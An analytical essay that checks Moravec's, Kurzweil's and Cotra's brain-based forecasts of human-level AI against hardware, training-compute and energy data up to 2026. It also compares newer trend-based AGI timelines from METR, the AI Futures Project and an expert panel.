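Moravec's forecasts of hardware speed were good, but he also expected the brain to need about 100 terabytes of memory, far more than any gaming card has. Kurzweil was wrong about the price by a factor of about 1,000 but right that large machines would pass 10^16 operations a second. Rathi (2022, *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*) notes that Fugaku ran at 488 × 10^15 operations a second in 2021 and concludes that the hardware prediction had come true. That is correct for 10^16, but Fugaku had only about a twentieth of the speed that Kurzweil's detailed simulation requires (own arithmetic).

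No human-level AI appeared when these machines crossed the thresholds. One reason is the amount of computation that training requires. Blue Gene/L, which met Moravec's requirement in 2005, would have needed about 95 years to train GPT-3, even at full speed and with enough memory. Fugaku would have needed about a week (own arithmetic).

Moravec also thought AI would have to wait for cheap machines, because nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial person when millions of real ones were available. Companies ended up spending far more than that, because one trained system can be copied to serve millions of users. Moravec himself had noticed that a robot's learning, unlike an animal's, can be copied from one machine to another.

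Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* gives Kurzweil's prediction that people will have largely mastered the software of intelligence by 2029, and O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, quotes him as saying that he had consistently named that year. The date may still prove right, or nearly so, but he based it on the expectation that neuroscientists would reverse-engineer the brain, with scanner resolution doubling every year and working models following soon after.

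Kurzweil agrees that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" and argues that understanding of the brain is growing exponentially. But as AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out, he never works out how many years that growth would take to produce the software, which would require knowing how much understanding the software needs.

### Trained networks without copied columns

Brain scans contributed very little to the AI systems of 2025 and 2026. Companies build large networks of simple artificial neurons without copying the design of a cortical column. They train these networks on clusters of accelerators, first on text and other data and then on tasks with checkable results.

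AI systems now match people at a growing number of tasks. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a post on the blog Telling the Future, describes their progress in forecasting world events, which requires research, probability and some judgement about how things usually go. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. In August, agents held five of the top ten places in a public forecasting tournament that was still running. The post's author works with a company that builds such agents, but he treats the tournaments as exhibitions rather than strict contests. A year earlier, he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people. The post also mentions that models have solved important open problems in mathematics.

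This is direct evidence for functional equivalence on particular tasks, and better evidence than any count of synapses. If a program forecasts elections as well as a skilled person, forecasting elections doesn't require copying the cortex. The same evidence supports Byrnes's general point that engineers can do without the brain's methods, but not his claim about a single gaming card. A standard server with eight H100s is about 11 times as fast as Carlsmith's 10^15 operations a second (own arithmetic), so a system that needs such a server doesn't show that the low estimates are right.

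Companies produced the software behind these abilities through optimisation, using enormous amounts of computing, rather than writing it by hand. This also changes what it means to say that only the software is missing, because finding better software can depend on having faster hardware. Moravec described an early example in 1998. Programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built detectors when computers ran 10 million instructions a second, and programs that learned from examples took over once computers passed 100 million.

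McCarthy could still be right that a 1970s computer would run an intelligent program if someone had it. But training GPT-3 on one, at a million operations a second, would take about 10 billion years (own arithmetic). In practice, when human-level AI arrives depends on how much hardware it takes to find the program, and estimates of the brain's speed don't measure that.

People disagree about whether these systems are general. Those who think they are, or nearly are, can point out that similar networks write software, prove theorems, analyse images and forecast politics without a separate design for each task. The objection that they only imitate text has become harder to defend as they solve problems whose answers nobody had written down.

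The case against concerns performance outside well-defined tasks. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that agents improved enormously at research and coding, while consumer products built on them did poorly. OpenAI's trial of a shopping agent with Walmart, for example, had disappointing results. Bad product design or customers' habits may explain some of this, so it is only modest evidence about intelligence.

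Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles*, makes the more basic objection that a language model starts from a question someone has already written. A driver who hears an odd rumble from the front right wheel has to notice it among the traffic, the weather and the car's usual noises, decide that it matters and put it into words before a language model can help. He adds that models are expensive to retrain and lose some of their general knowledge when adapted to a narrow task, whereas people learn from single events as they go.

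Agents that browse, run programs and read the results have weakened the first part of this objection, because they now collect some of their own information, though mostly inside computers. The part about lasting learning is more serious, since it applies to office work as well as driving. On current evidence, these systems are much more general than any earlier ones but less general than a person. People who disagree about the label "AGI" often agree on most of the facts.

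### Watts against watts, and joules per task

A brain runs on about 20 watts and an H100 on several hundred. A common estimate is that a data centre uses 1,000 to 10,000 times as much power as a brain, which is 20 to 200 kilowatts. At 2 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and networks, that is enough for 10 to 100 chips (own arithmetic). That many chips would fill a few racks, so the estimate is far too low for a large AI data centre.

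A fair comparison between AI chips and the brain has to divide the energy each uses by the work it does. If 100 H100s handle 1,000 conversations at once, each conversation takes 200 watts, ten times the brain's power, and the answers come much faster than a person could type them.

Olin-Ammentorp compares the energy people and language models use per token. Tokens are the pieces of words that language models read and write. People talk at 100 to 300 words a minute, and he counts two tokens per word, so a person using 20 watts spends 2 to 6 joules per token (own arithmetic). Public measurements of language models on the A10, an older and fairly small Nvidia GPU, show similar or lower figures.

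This shows that brains are not vastly more efficient than AI at everything. It doesn't establish that AI has caught up, because the comparison includes any model that scores at least as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could barely stay on topic. Larger models use more energy per token. Talking is also close to the fastest way people produce language, and careful writing is far slower.

Energy per completed task depends on two more quantities:

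energy per completed task = energy per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Suppose a person needs four hours to research and write a 1,000-word memo. The brain, running at 20 watts, uses 288 kilojoules in that time. A model that uses 5 joules per token needs 10 kilojoules to write the memo directly in 2,000 tokens. If it first works through 100,000 tokens of searching and reasoning, it needs 510 kilojoules, and if only half its memos are usable, it needs 1,020 kilojoules per usable memo. Depending on how it works, the model therefore uses about 1/29 as much energy as the brain or about 3.5 times as much. This is our own calculation, and the time, token counts and success rate are assumed for illustration. It leaves out the rest of the person's body, which brings the total to around 100 watts, and the work of checking the model's memo.

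The AI's energy use also includes training. A leading model of 2025 took about 10^25 operations to train, which would use about 4 gigawatt-hours on H100s at full speed. That is as much energy as 750 brains use in their first thirty years (own arithmetic). Spread over millions of users, training adds little energy per task, but for a model with few users it could use more energy than everything else.

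Olin-Ammentorp also estimates that the brain performs about 20 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt, or 50 femtojoules per operation. He lists 500 billion synapses among his inputs, but his result requires about 500 trillion, so the printed number must be a slip. An H100 uses roughly 500 femtojoules per operation when it multiplies dense matrices, ten times as much as the brain. The most efficient simulation of the cortical microcircuit uses 13 nanojoules per event, about 260,000 times the brain's figure (own arithmetic). Existing chips are therefore fairly close to the brain's efficiency when they run networks designed for them, but extremely far from it when they simulate a cortical column.

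### What forecasters now use instead

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy published the best-known brain-based forecast of human-level AI, usually called Bio Anchors. She estimated how much computing it would take to train such an AI from several biological comparisons, including the brain's speed and the total computing done by animals during evolution. She then projected when a company could afford that much computing, and her forecast centred on the 2050s.

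Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the lateness of Cotra's forecast to its estimate of growth in effective compute, which is the amount of computing available, adjusted for how efficiently algorithms use it. The forecast, like a later version by Tom Davidson, had effective compute growing about 3.6-fold a year, while later data from Epoch AI gave 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of by 30%. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input and relied mainly on one study of image classifiers. With the newer data, Davidson's model gives 2030.

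The effect of the growth rate is easy to calculate. The forecast involved a gap of about 12 orders of magnitude:

- at 3.6-fold a year, 12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 = 22 years
- at 10.7-fold a year, 12 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 = 12 years

By comparison, a 1,000-fold error in the brain estimate moves the date by about five years at the slower rate and three at the faster one (own arithmetic). So as long as growth continues, the dispute over how much a neuron computes affects the date less than it seems to. If shortages of power or money slow growth, each order of magnitude will take longer and the dispute will matter more.

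*Astral Codex Ten* treats this as a partial success for the method. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the computing needed for AGI is the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. This objection is reasonable, because a growth rate gives a date only once the target is fixed, and biology offered targets many orders of magnitude apart. The Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the more modest use of such estimates to limit the range of plausible dates. That seems about right, though the bounds are loose and the upper ones depend on how inefficient a search for the software could be.

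Many forecasters now extrapolate from trends in what AI systems can do. The research group METR measures how long tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses the trend in these task lengths to set the requirement for automated coding, whereas earlier models based their requirements on the brain. Its forecasters still credit Moravec and Kurzweil with a surprisingly good record for their time.

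| Forecast | What it predicts | Date | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | transformative AI | 2050s | biological comparisons and growth in computing |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | measured speed of AI research |
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 | not a hardware estimate |
| LEAP expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI, with a strict definition | 2050 (median) | experts' judgement |

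Forecasts that expect AGI soon have shifted both later and earlier. In February 2026, Observer reports, the *AI 2027* team judged that progress had reached about two thirds of the pace they expected, and moved their AGI forecast later, to between 2029 and 2032. In November they moved it earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI may cause about 80% of the acceleration. All the team's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean a system good enough that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI.

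METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, a wide range for such an influential number, and Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made mistakes. Measured trends avoid the guesswork of converting neurons into operations, but METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a forecast that moves by several years in nine months depends heavily on recent news.

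Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were also too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow. These errors are a good reason to expect AGI before 2050, the panel's median, but 18 months of results can't show how much earlier.

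The two camps are also predicting different things. The panel's definition, as given in Lee's (2026) Korean comparison of forecasts, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, requires AI to outdo the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost. The *State of AI Report* gives no definition, so nobody will be able to grade its prediction properly. A superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 and still fall short of the panel's standard, for example because it costs too much or can't do most other jobs. The AI Futures forecasters expect such a researcher to close those gaps quickly by improving AI further. A median of 2050 makes sense only if that takes much longer or the researcher arrives late.
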